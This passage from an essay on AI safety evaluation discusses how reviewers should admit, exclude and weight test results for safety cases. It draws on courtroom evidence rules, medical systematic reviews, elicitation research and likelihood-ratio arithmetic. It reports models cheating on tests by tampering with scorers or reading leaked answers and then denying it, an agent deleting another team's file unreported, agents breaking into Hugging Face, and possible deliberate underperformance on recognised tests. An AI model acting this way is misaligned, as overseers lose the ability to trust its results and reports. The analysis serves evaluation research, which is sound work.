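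Juries also have trouble disregarding inadmissible evidence. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and a judge's instruction to ignore it did not remove the effect. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes Steblay and colleagues describing the effect as small but quite robust.

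These findings create a serious problem for a two-step review by one person. If the reviewer excludes the security researcher's report because it has no logs, and then weighs the developer's tests, the report will probably still influence the result, but the reviewer won't mention that influence in the written reasons. A one-step reviewer would at least have to write down how much weight they gave the report, and the developer could dispute the figure.

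Wistrich and colleagues recommend that one judge handle matters before trial and another decide the case. A safety organisation could similarly have one person check each result against the conditions and pass only the admitted ones to the assessor. Two people would then have to learn the case. Strict separation would also be dangerous for adverse evidence, so the person checking results should be able to order a new test in response to the researcher's report, even if the assessor never reads that report. Wistrich and colleagues also prefer clear rules to flexible standards, because a flexible standard encourages people to argue for admission, which forces the judge to look at more of the evidence.

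The comparison with courts is probably a little too pessimistic. Judges exclude a private admission to a lawyer to protect the lawyer-client relationship, not because they doubt it, whereas a safety reviewer would mostly exclude results for being unreliable. In an experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers (1997), mock jurors followed an instruction to disregard evidence that lacked credibility, but not evidence that a judge had excluded on a technicality. Steblay and colleagues also found that jurors may comply better if the judge gives a reason. A reviewer might therefore be able to disregard a test of the wrong version. An unverified report of a takeover would be harder to disregard, since it could easily be true.

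The jury research also supports a different objection to two steps, that readers will take "admitted" to mean "reliable". Steblay and colleagues found that when lawyers contested evidence and the judge allowed it, the ruling drew attention to the evidence and increased its effect on verdicts. An executive who learns that a reviewer has admitted twelve tests may well think that all twelve have passed some sort of quality check. The reviewer can reduce this risk by listing admitted results only with their weights and the claims for which they were admitted, as in "admitted as weak evidence about the April version". But a short summary for ministers will tend to leave out these qualifications. A one-step review avoids the problem because it doesn't label any evidence "admitted".

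### Eligibility and risk of bias in medical reviews

Medical researchers have long used a two-step review in which specialists carry out both steps. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, sets out the procedure in its *Cochrane Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Interventions*. Before searching for studies, the reviewers write a protocol that states which patients, treatments and study designs are eligible. Many reviews admit only randomised trials. Reviewers must not exclude an eligible trial just because it doesn't report its outcomes in a usable form, since the trial's researchers may have left out results they didn't like.

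The reviewers then rate the risk of bias in each trial's results. They consider the randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, how researchers measured the outcome, and whether they selected which result to report. Two people normally make these ratings independently. A trial can therefore be eligible and still have a high risk of bias. Reviewers often print a trial's ratings beside its result, which helps prevent readers from taking "admitted" to mean "reliable".

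Cochrane advises reviewers either to restrict the main analysis to trials at low risk of bias, which amounts to excluding the weaker trials late, or to present separate analyses for different levels of risk. Its Handbook discourages them from pooling trials of mixed quality and only discussing the risk in the text, because the warnings tend to disappear from the abstract and conclusions. It also advises against reducing a trial's statistical weight according to its quality, because nobody has a sound basis for choosing the weights and an average that includes a biased trial remains biased even if that trial counts for less.

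*The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis* (Jüni et al., 1999) shows how arbitrary quality scores can be. The study applied 25 published scales to the same 17 trials comparing two blood-thinning treatments for surgical patients. On six of the scales, the newer treatment looked better only in the low-quality trials, while on seven others it looked better only in the high-quality trials. Weights can be just as arbitrary as the cut-offs that defenders of one-step review object to, and a false weight is harder to spot.

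This is consistent with Good's theorem, which requires a likelihood ratio that already allows for bias, not a smaller share of an average. Medicine has some of the data needed to estimate such a ratio. Jelena Savović and colleagues (2012) examined 1,973 trials and found that those without clear double-blinding exaggerated the benefits of treatment by 13% on average. AI evaluators have no comparable record of how far a basic scaffold or a small token budget distorts results. Until they do, a one-step reviewer has to guess the discount, and the theorem doesn't protect against bad guesses.

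Medical reviewers have also tightened their admission rules when they doubted that data were genuine. In 2022 Maria Popp and colleagues updated a Cochrane review of ivermectin as a treatment for covid-19. They dropped seven of the 14 trials in the previous version, six because the researchers had not registered them in advance and one because it was not randomised. Registration is quick to check and does not depend on whether the result was favourable. It also makes it harder for researchers to hide trials that went badly, the kind of selection that safety reviewers have most trouble detecting.

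None of this shows whether excluding trials or down-weighting them leads to more accurate conclusions. A fair comparison would need treatments whose true effects were already known from better evidence than the trials under review.

The medical procedure also shows how a reviewer could penalise one defect twice. Reviewers finish by rating their certainty in the evidence as a whole, and they can lower the rating for risk of bias. If they have already removed the high-risk trials from the main analysis, they shouldn't also lower the rating because of those trials. A safety reviewer could make the same mistake by excluding the five puzzle tests for using an earlier version and then trusting the good test less because the developer also submitted those five. Trusting it less would be fair only if the five tests were evidence of how the developer ran the good one.

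The weight of an admitted result should depend on what the testers did, not on how narrowly the result met a condition. If the minimum is ten attempts, a test with eleven should be weighted for eleven attempts, with no further deduction for being close to the minimum. A basic scaffold is both a failure of elicitation and a difference from real use, so the reviewer should record which adjustment covers it. Otherwise the scaffold will count twice, even in a one-step review.

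## Deciding which results to admit

Nobody wrote the existing standards for AI evaluations as an admission test, but a reviewer can assemble one from them. It would have six conditions:

1. The result concerns the system named in the claim.
2. The result bears on that claim.
3. The tester recorded the configuration and every attempt.
4. Someone checked the scoring.
5. The test could have detected the capability.
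6. No known leak decided the outcome.

Comparing version numbers takes minutes and reading transcripts can take days, so it makes sense to work through the list in this order and stop when a result fails a condition in a way that can't be fixed. The developer should have the list before it starts testing. A reassuring result has to meet all six conditions, while an adverse one should have to meet far fewer.

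### The system and the claim

Outside testers often work on a model before the developer has finished it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, assessed a "near-final checkpoint" of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5. On a strict reading of the first condition, neither assessment could support a safety case for the released model. That seems too harsh, since it would discourage outside testing before release. A reviewer could instead admit a test of a closely related checkpoint if the developer identifies it exactly and lists what changed afterwards. The reviewer would then consider how much those changes matter when deciding how much weight to give the test.

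The fictional developer's five puzzle tests currently fail this condition because they were run on an earlier version of the model, and the developer has not explained how the new version differs.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* proposes three questions for judging whether a result is relevant to a claim: what someone is claiming about the system, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. For example, solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad doesn't show that a model has the mathematical reasoning of a human expert, which also takes common sense and adaptability. A reviewer shouldn't demand a full answer to the third question before admitting a result. As with relevance in court, the result only has to make the claim somewhat more or less likely. The size of the remaining gap between the test and the claim affects how much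 weight the result gets.

It also helps if the developer says in advance which scores would count for and against the claim. Otherwise, if the model does well on a dangerous task, the developer can decide afterwards that the task was too easy to matter.

### Records that let someone else check the test

The condition on records comes mainly from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They were concerned that developers' reports on new models often leave out basic details of the tests. In one of their examples, OpenAI tested its o3 model on a biology benchmark called ProtocolQA but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, which made the test harder and more realistic. Unless the developer documents such changes, a reader may compare the score with published scores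 from a different version of the test.

The standard covers six subjects: the relevant threat, how the testers built and scored the test, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. It requires reports to state the exact model version and the safeguards active during testing. The safeguards matter because a developer could report results only for a model trained to refuse, which would look less dangerous than it would be after someone got around the refusals.

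A reviewer deciding whether to admit a result needs only part of what STREAM asks for. The reviewer needs the model version, the tools, the safeguards, the scoring method and the number of runs, because nobody can tell what a failure means without them. STREAM also calls for predictions of how models will perform in the near future, but their absence is no reason to exclude a result.

Publishing some details would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. A reviewer could accept the statement in place of the details.

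STREAM sets rules for reporting and does not judge the quality of the test. A developer could comply fully while reporting that it gave the model only two attempts and a basic scaffold. The checklist also covers the number of runs in each reported evaluation, but not evaluations that the developer ran and left out. The condition that testers record every attempt therefore has to cover unreported evaluations too, because a reviewer who sees five failures needs to know whether there were also three successes.

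For AI agents, even a full description of the test may not establish what happened in a particular run. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a measure of whether someone could reconstruct an agent's decision from the records. Suppose two testers both report that a monitor blocked an attack. If one kept records of the agent's actions, its permissions and the monitor's input, while the other kept little more than a success flag, a reviewer can check only the first result.

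Solozobov defines eight properties, each scored from 0 to 1. Five concern what the records show about the agent's actions, its permissions, what the monitor could see, the policy in force and who was responsible. The other three concern whether someone could replay the decision under changed conditions, whether the evidence is sufficient for the claim, and whether the agent's awareness of being tested might have distorted the outcome.

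Solozobov's released software is simpler and checks twelve fields. Four sets of records that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833, and no run that he scored had records good enough for a replay. He also made up two examples to show how a developer could use the score to control releases. The check blocked the version with ordinary records, which scored 0.542, and passed the version with fuller records, which scored 0.667. If all twelve fields count equally, the two versions differ by one and a half fields.

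This is an early demonstration by Solozobov, who worked alone, used existing records from one real testing system and some generic files, and ran no models. The study does not establish that results above the cut-off are right more often than results below it. A total score also lets good records on minor points make up for a gap on a vital one, a fault that Graydon and Holloway found in some confidence calculations. For example, the fictional developer claims that its model cannot take over a network *without a person steering it*. Records that omitted any human help would be useless for that claim, even if they were otherwise complete. A reviewer would do better to name the few fields the claim depends on and require all of them.

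### Reading the transcripts

Good records are of little use unless someone reads them, because an agent can get a passing score without doing the task. How often models cheat varies widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%, so knowing who developed a model isn't enough to predict how often it cheats.

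Cheating in this test includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent had to free space in a build cache (a store of files that programmers reuse) shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report this. An automatic scorer that measured only free disk space would have recorded a success.

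These rates come from ordinary office and programming work, so a reviewer can't apply them directly to tests of dangerous skills. But cheating is common in hacking tests too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. When the prompt didn't forbid cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved 26.1% honestly. More than a third of the passes involved cheating, for example by finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test's own files. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from a well-known hacking benchmark.

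Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest prompt reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more. Asking the models afterwards whether they cheated isn't reliable either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five models on hacking tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most would not admit it.

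Evaluators also need to examine failed runs. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that a model may fail because the task was ambiguous, the testing software was broken, the model refused to try, or it spent its whole budget trying to fool the scorer. Each of these can produce the same score of zero, which does not show that the model lacked the skill.

Reading every transcript takes a lot of work, but guidance published by the UK AI Security Institute recommends checks such as transcript analysis even when resources are limited. For a test of a dangerous capability, a reasonable minimum is to read every success and a random sample of failures. A modest sample can catch common faults. If a broken tool spoiled one run in ten, a reader who checked 20 runs would miss the problem about 12% of the time.

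### Whether the test could have found anything

A test that no model could pass will always produce reassuring results, so before reviewers admit a model's failure as evidence, they need some sign that success was possible. The best sign is a positive control, in which a model known to have the capability passes the test. This also helps reviewers decide how much weight to give the result. If no available model has the capability, the next best sign is a skilled person completing the task with the same tools.

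Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would give this kind of justification a much larger role. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they examine the usual inference that a model is safe because it fails at proxy tasks. This inference assumes that the evaluators' list of threats is complete, that a model must be able to do the proxy tasks to carry out the threats, and that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability.

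Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many such assumptions. They argue that regulators who rely on evaluations should require developers to state and defend each assumption, and should halt AI development if the defence is inadequate, as they would if a test revealed unacceptable danger.

Barnett and Thiergart's rule would have much greater consequences than an admission test. When a reviewer excludes a developer's test, the developer loses one piece of evidence and may have others. Under their rule, a poor justification is itself grounds for stopping development, so a developer could gain nothing from a test that could not find a problem. If they are right about the state of the science, the rule would immediately halt much of frontier AI development, which is the obvious objection to it. Whether that counts against the rule depends on how dangerous one thinks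 the models are.

A reviewer who rejects the halt can still use the assumptions. Those about proxy tasks and elicitation apply to individual results and fit the conditions on relevance and detection. No single test can meet or fail the assumption that the threat list is complete, so that assumption belongs in the judgement of sufficiency.

### Leaks and other defects that exclude a result

A leak of test questions should exclude a result only if there is good reason to think the leak decided the outcome. Suspicion alone should only reduce the result's weight, since almost any public benchmark might be in a model's training data. Evaluators can make leaks less likely by hiding the questions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, and MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers describing an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's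 test prompts".

The table applies the same distinction to elicitation and test-deployment mismatch. A defect excludes a result if it leaves no sound way to connect the outcome with the claim, and lowers the result's weight if it only weakens that connection.

| Area | Excludes the result | Only lowers its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | The model refused every attempt, or a broken tool stopped it from trying | Testers used a basic scaffold, few attempts or a small token budget |
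| Elicitation | Nothing suggests that any model or person could have passed | A positive control passed, but not reliably |
| Mismatch | Testers used another version and nobody can say what changed | Testers used a near-final checkpoint and the developer listed the changes |
| Mismatch | Safeguards blocked the model, but the claim is about the model without them | The test network was simpler than real ones or had no defenders |
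| Contamination | The transcript shows the model copying a leaked answer | The questions were public, but there is no sign that the model used them |

The entries on elicitation and mismatch concern cases where a model's failure on a test is offered as evidence of safety. Contamination mostly undermines passes. If a model had seen the answers to a hacking test and still failed, its failure would be stronger evidence of inability, provided that it was trying to succeed. But a leak can easily undermine the reassurance from a high score on a test of *good* behaviour.

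Some defects can justify either excluding a result or giving it less weight, depending on their severity. If a token budget is too small for anyone to finish the task, the test could not have detected the capability, and the reviewer should exclude a failure. If the budget is tight but sufficient, it should affect only the weight given to the result.

### A lower bar for adverse results

A success is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a failure is that it lacks one. A wider range of people also report successes than failures. A developer can meet every condition because it controls the model, the logs and the timing. An outside researcher may not know which version answered their requests, since the developer can update the model without changing the product name.

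Mistakes about adverse and reassuring results also have different consequences. In the earlier example, releasing a dangerous model had a value of -90 and holding it back had a value of 0. Suppose investigating an adverse report reduces the value by 1 and reliably establishes whether the model is dangerous. If the reviewer would otherwise release the model, investigating is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 1 in 90 chance that the report is right. There is no similar argument for admitting a doubtful reassuring result, because the developer can run a better test.

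A single standard for admitting results would also be easy to misuse. Suppose a model succeeds in three of a developer's 20 attempts at an attack, and all three successes came during setup, before the developer switched on full logging. If the reviewer excludes every result without full logs, the record shows 17 failures in 17 attempts. This can happen without the developer planning it, but a developer that knows the rule has little reason to log its early experiments.

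A developer could also exclude unfavorable results in other ways. After an adverse result, it could train the model slightly further and argue that the result concerns another version. It could search for leaks only after successes. It could also demand that an outside researcher supply the version number, which only the developer can look up.

An adverse result should therefore be admissible if someone describes what the model did in enough detail to investigate, and if that behavior would count against a claim in the safety case. A result from an earlier version of the model should also be admissible, because later training often adds abilities. The developer can respond that it has since removed the ability, but it should have to show this.

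A low bar will let in many false alarms. Kouremetis's audit suggests that a large share of apparent hacking successes may be cheating, and a competitor or a publicity seeker could submit reports in bad faith. Admitting a report obliges the reviewer to look into it but not to believe it, so the reviewer should deal with false alarms by checking admitted reports quickly and giving the weak ones little weight.

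On these terms, the security researcher's one-page report is admissible, although it would not be if its result were reassuring. It describes a takeover of a company-style network, which the developer says the model cannot do. The report omits the model version and the amount of human help, but the developer can search its own records for the researcher's sessions and might establish both within a day.

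### Limits, repairs and the log of exclusions

A reviewer should admit each result for a stated claim, much as a judge can limit evidence to one purpose under Rule 105. The five puzzle tests can still support a claim about the earlier version. If a model passed a hacking test by reading the answer from protected files, the pass is not evidence that it can solve the puzzle. But it may be evidence that the model can get around the restrictions on its environment, so the reviewer could exclude the pass as support for a claim about hacking skill and admit it as evidence against a claim about containment.

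Many defects can be repaired. If the scorer was faulty but the transcripts survive, someone can score the runs again. If the developer tested the wrong version, it can repeat the test on the right one, which should be quick for short puzzles. A leaked test needs new questions, as when OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench from recently disclosed vulnerabilities.

Incomplete records can sometimes be repaired too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes work at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The three investigators had planned to spend two days there, but they returned for two days in early August because they had questions about how OpenAI had put the data together. Their second report said that the data were still incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back ten days later to study a fuller set of transcripts.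 A reviewer who had made a final ruling after the first visit would have had much poorer evidence.

The reviewer should set a deadline for fixing flaws in reassuring results. Otherwise, a developer could keep a doubtful result under consideration until the release date forced a decision. The reviewer should keep adverse results open until someone has answered them.

The reviewer should log each excluded result, with who offered it, the claim it was meant to support or undermine, the condition it failed, and what would make it admissible. Anyone who reads the log can see whether the exclusions mostly favour the developer. If a reviewer has excluded nine of ten adverse results and two of twenty reassuring ones, somebody should ask why. The log also preserves results that may matter later, for instance if the developer makes a new claim. The person who assigns the weights should probably not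 read the log until they have finished, because judges did badly at ignoring persuasive evidence they had excluded.

### Who should rule

The developer could apply most of the conditions faster than anyone else because it has the logs, knows what changed between versions and can ask the testers what they did. But it also wants to release the model, and if it decided which results to admit, it would be choosing which of its own failures and successes counted. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that companies that make and sell AI also play a key part in designing and promoting evaluations, which serve as marketing as well as evidence.

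Developers do not seem eager to give up that role. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, describes risk assessment as internal teams' work, which outside assessments can "complement and support" where appropriate.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company but for another organisation. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Access to earlier stages would also help reviewers decide which results to admit, because an evaluator inside the company can find tests that the developer ran but did not report.

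Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. This suits an admission test, because judging whether a result is relevant requires a definite claim. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

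The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the same month with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees. It says evaluators should not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on their findings. Companies should use several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. The letter also calls for protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering result. It would let evaluators speak directly to the board, but would not empower them to exclude a test or make a company consider one.

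OpenAI signed its first agreements in November 2026, with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits of their work. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

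One of the terms Mowshowitz quotes would directly affect which results are admitted. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions a successful attack that never reached the test logs. OpenAI could keep this result out of the published assessment by declining to confirm it. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. That is a useful safeguard, but readers would not learn what the engineer said.

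Embedded evaluators also depend on the company for future access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the Forum's independence standard, for not addressing this dependence. He also argues that its employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies and pending offers from them, and that it allows evaluators' donors to hold undisclosed stakes in the industry. His example is an invented evaluator who softens a report in the hope of a job, so his argument rests on incentives. METR's terms at OpenAI were stricter than many. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI set the range of dates METR could investigate.

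An auditor checks afterwards whether the company followed stated rules. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits compulsory. Auditors are well suited to checking whether a report gives the model version or whether exclusions favour the developer, since neither requires them to be better hackers than the testers. But they mostly see the records that exist, so an auditor who visits for a week is unlikely to discover an unlogged success. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has some of the same incentives as an embedded evaluator.

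Dividing the work among the developer, an embedded evaluator and an auditor would use the strengths of each. The developer would assemble the records and propose which results to admit. The evaluator would rule on them, search for missing attempts and be able to admit adverse results without the developer's consent. The auditor would inspect the log of exclusions and settle disputes. METR and Apollo also design and run tests themselves, and an evaluator has as much reason as a developer to think its own test was good. The auditor would therefore also have to rule on any tests the evaluator ran.

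## Adjusting weight for elicitation effort

A test that a model failed can meet all six conditions for admission even if the testers made only a modest effort to help the model succeed. The reviewer then has to judge how much a better effort might have changed the result. In an extreme example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model scored 0.08% on a mathematics benchmark when limited to eight tokens per answer and 93.18% when limited to 1,024, with the same prompts and scoring rule.

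### Why a score is a lower bound

OpenAI treats a score as a lower bound because elicitation keeps improving. Even with today's techniques, nobody can try every combination of prompts, tools and resources, so someone else might elicit better performance from the model.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists several ways to raise a score. Testers can rewrite the prompts, adjust settings such as how random the answers are, fine-tune the model on similar tasks, get around its safeguards, or build a scaffold that gives it tools. They can also allow more attempts or more tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research indicates that such techniques can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

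Scores can also be too high for reasons other than cheating. AISI warns that testers will overestimate a model if they tune their methods on the same tasks they use for the final test. A high score may also be due mostly to the scaffold rather than the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bug-hunting pipeline built around a very small model found all nine flaws planted in a program. Without the pipeline's handcrafted parts, the model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program. When a pipeline succeeds like this, a reviewer should ask how well it would do with a different model.

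### How much effort raises scores

The most systematic measurements come from AISI. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual and up to 999 answers allowed per task. The gains below are averages in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
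|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

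The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The gains from larger budgets on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

The gains from repeated submissions depend on someone being able to pick out the model's best answer. An attacker can usually see whether a hacking attempt worked, but a user seeking medical advice might not know which answer to trust. On HealthBench, models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

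Models perform better on hacking tests when they have larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in its suite of short hacking challenges were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work, rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so a budget that was large enough to test an older model may be too small for a newer one.

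The evidence on scaffolds is mixed. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on a popular coding benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Changing the prompt and the randomness setting mattered less. One model's score on 198 science questions ranged from 74% to 80% across those changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

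*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* found a 28-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two task sets. The study's hypothesis was that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but Opus gained more from the better scaffolds than Anthropic's two smaller models did. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software bug, and counting those runs as failures halves the gap. The simplest scaffold also came with different tools, which may explain part of the difference.

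*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) found no such effect. Two commercial coding tools, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5, did no better than METR's own general-purpose scaffolds, to within chance. Raising Claude Code's token budget fourfold, to 32 million, barely changed the result. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found differences of only 0 to 8 points in pass rates, although some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens as others per solved task. This difference in token use might explain some of the disagreement, because an inefficient scaffold does little harm if the budget is generous but could use up a small budget before the model finishes.

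A reviewer therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as adding ten points for a basic scaffold. None of these experiments involved fine-tuning, so they don't show how much an attacker could gain by training the model further.

### The weight of a clean run

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur (2026) calculates how much it should reassure a reviewer when a tester sends a model hundreds of harmful requests and gets no harmful answers. Kaur works at the security company APIsec, which might benefit if developers paid for more skilled testing, but anyone can check the algebra.

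Let p₁ be the probability that a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to any one prompt, and p₀ the same probability for an acceptably safe model. A dangerous model then gives a harmless answer with probability 1 − p₁. If the prompts are independent, it gives n harmless answers in a row with probability (1 − p₁)ⁿ. Dividing by the same expression for the safe model gives the likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio of a clean run = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

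When both rates are small, this is close to e^(−n(p₁ − p₀)). Ignoring its sign, the exponent is the number of extra harmful answers a tester would expect from a dangerous model.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a dangerous model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time and a safe one 0.05%. Over 520 prompts, the dangerous model would give an average of 0.26 more harmful answers than the safe one. A run with no harmful answers would be 0.77 times as likely with the dangerous model as with the safe one, so it would lower a reviewer's probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 44%.

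The same benchmark is far more useful if the dangerous model's rate is 1% and the safe model's is 0.5%. About 458 clean prompts then give a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which shifts the odds tenfold towards safety. The number needed grows as harm becomes rarer. If the safe model's rate stays at half the dangerous model's, the same shift takes 4,602 clean prompts when the dangerous model's rate is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%.

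Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result could shift the odds within a feasible budget. If testers can run 100,000 prompts, a clean run cannot halve the odds that the model is dangerous when a dangerous model would do harm less than about once in 72,000 prompts. Kaur does not claim that help with biological or nuclear weapons is that rare, because nobody has good estimates. But if it is, a bigger benchmark won't resolve the question, and the developer needs another kind of evidence.

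These figures depend heavily on what counts as safe. Kaur compares a dangerous model with one that does half as much harm, but the natural comparison for an inability claim is with a model that cannot produce the harm at all. If the dangerous model's rate is 0.1%, setting p₀ to zero lowers the ratio for 520 clean prompts from 0.77 to 0.59, which is still weak evidence but noticeably stronger.

Kaur also argues that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. If a dangerous model answers 1% of prompts harmfully and a safe one 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as a run with one harmful answer. This is true but easy to misread, because both results point towards safety. A dangerous model would give about five harmful answers, so a run with only one has a likelihood ratio of about 0.15. The comparison concerns how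 often a model does harm. If the developer claims that the model cannot do something, one genuine success is close to decisive against that claim, as Kaur recognises.

### Measuring weight with positive controls

Kaur's main point is that these rates depend on the testing procedure as well as the model. A skilled attacker may get a harmful answer from a model that refuses every prompt in a standard list. Kaur therefore replaces p₁ and p₀ with q₁ and q₀, the probabilities that a given procedure elicits a harmful answer from a dangerous model and from a safe one. The formula stays the same, but n now counts repetitions of the whole procedure.

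Kaur illustrates the formula with made-up rates. Suppose an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.11. A fixed list of prompts with success rates of 0.1% against dangerous models and 0.05% against safe ones would need about 4,400 clean answers to match that. If the expert campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, five failures in a row would carry slightly less weight than the single failure in the first case. A red team's success rate against dangerous models is therefore not enough to establish the weight of a failure.

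In a hacking test, q₁ is how often a capable model passes, and q₀ is how often an incapable one passes through cheating or faulty scoring. The earlier test of ten attempts had a q₁ of 80% and a q₀ of 5%, so a failure had a likelihood ratio of 0.21. Better elicitation that raised q₁ to 95% would cut the ratio to 0.05, while eliminating every false pass would only cut it to 0.20. Testers should therefore put most of their effort into elicitation if they want a failure to be more convincing, and into catching false passes if they want a success to be.

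Testers can estimate q₁ by running the whole procedure on a positive control and counting how often it passes. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report the result.

The control should use the same set-up as the real test. *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark for the software that runs coding agents, includes a test of whether the software stops an agent from reading a file outside its permitted folder. The control opens the same file with a different tool. If that also fails, the file was unreadable anyway, so the software gets no credit for protecting it. In a hacking test, a control with better tools or a larger budget than the model under review would make the test look more sensitive than it was.

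A few control runs leave the control's true pass rate uncertain. If the control passes five times out of five, its true pass rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. With 20 passes out of 20, the lower limit is 86%. If q₀ is 5%, a cautious reviewer using these lower limits would give a later failure a likelihood ratio of 0.47 after five control passes and 0.15 after 20.

The choice of control matters too. Mythos Preview took over AISI's 32-step network in three of ten attempts. A test would miss a model of that ability about 70% of the time with one attempt and about 3% of the time with ten. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a harder network in every completed run, so a developer that used it as the control could easily conclude that one attempt was enough. The best control is a model only just capable of the harm. Such a model may be hard to find, and a reviewer who has to accept a stronger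 one should lower the estimate of q₁.

A model may also underperform deliberately when it recognises a test. If it does, a control that performs at its full ability will make the test look more sensitive than it is.

### When trials are not independent

Kaur's formula raises a single probability to the nth power, which is correct only if the trials are independent. Trials on benchmark prompts often aren't independent, because many of the prompts are rewordings of a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

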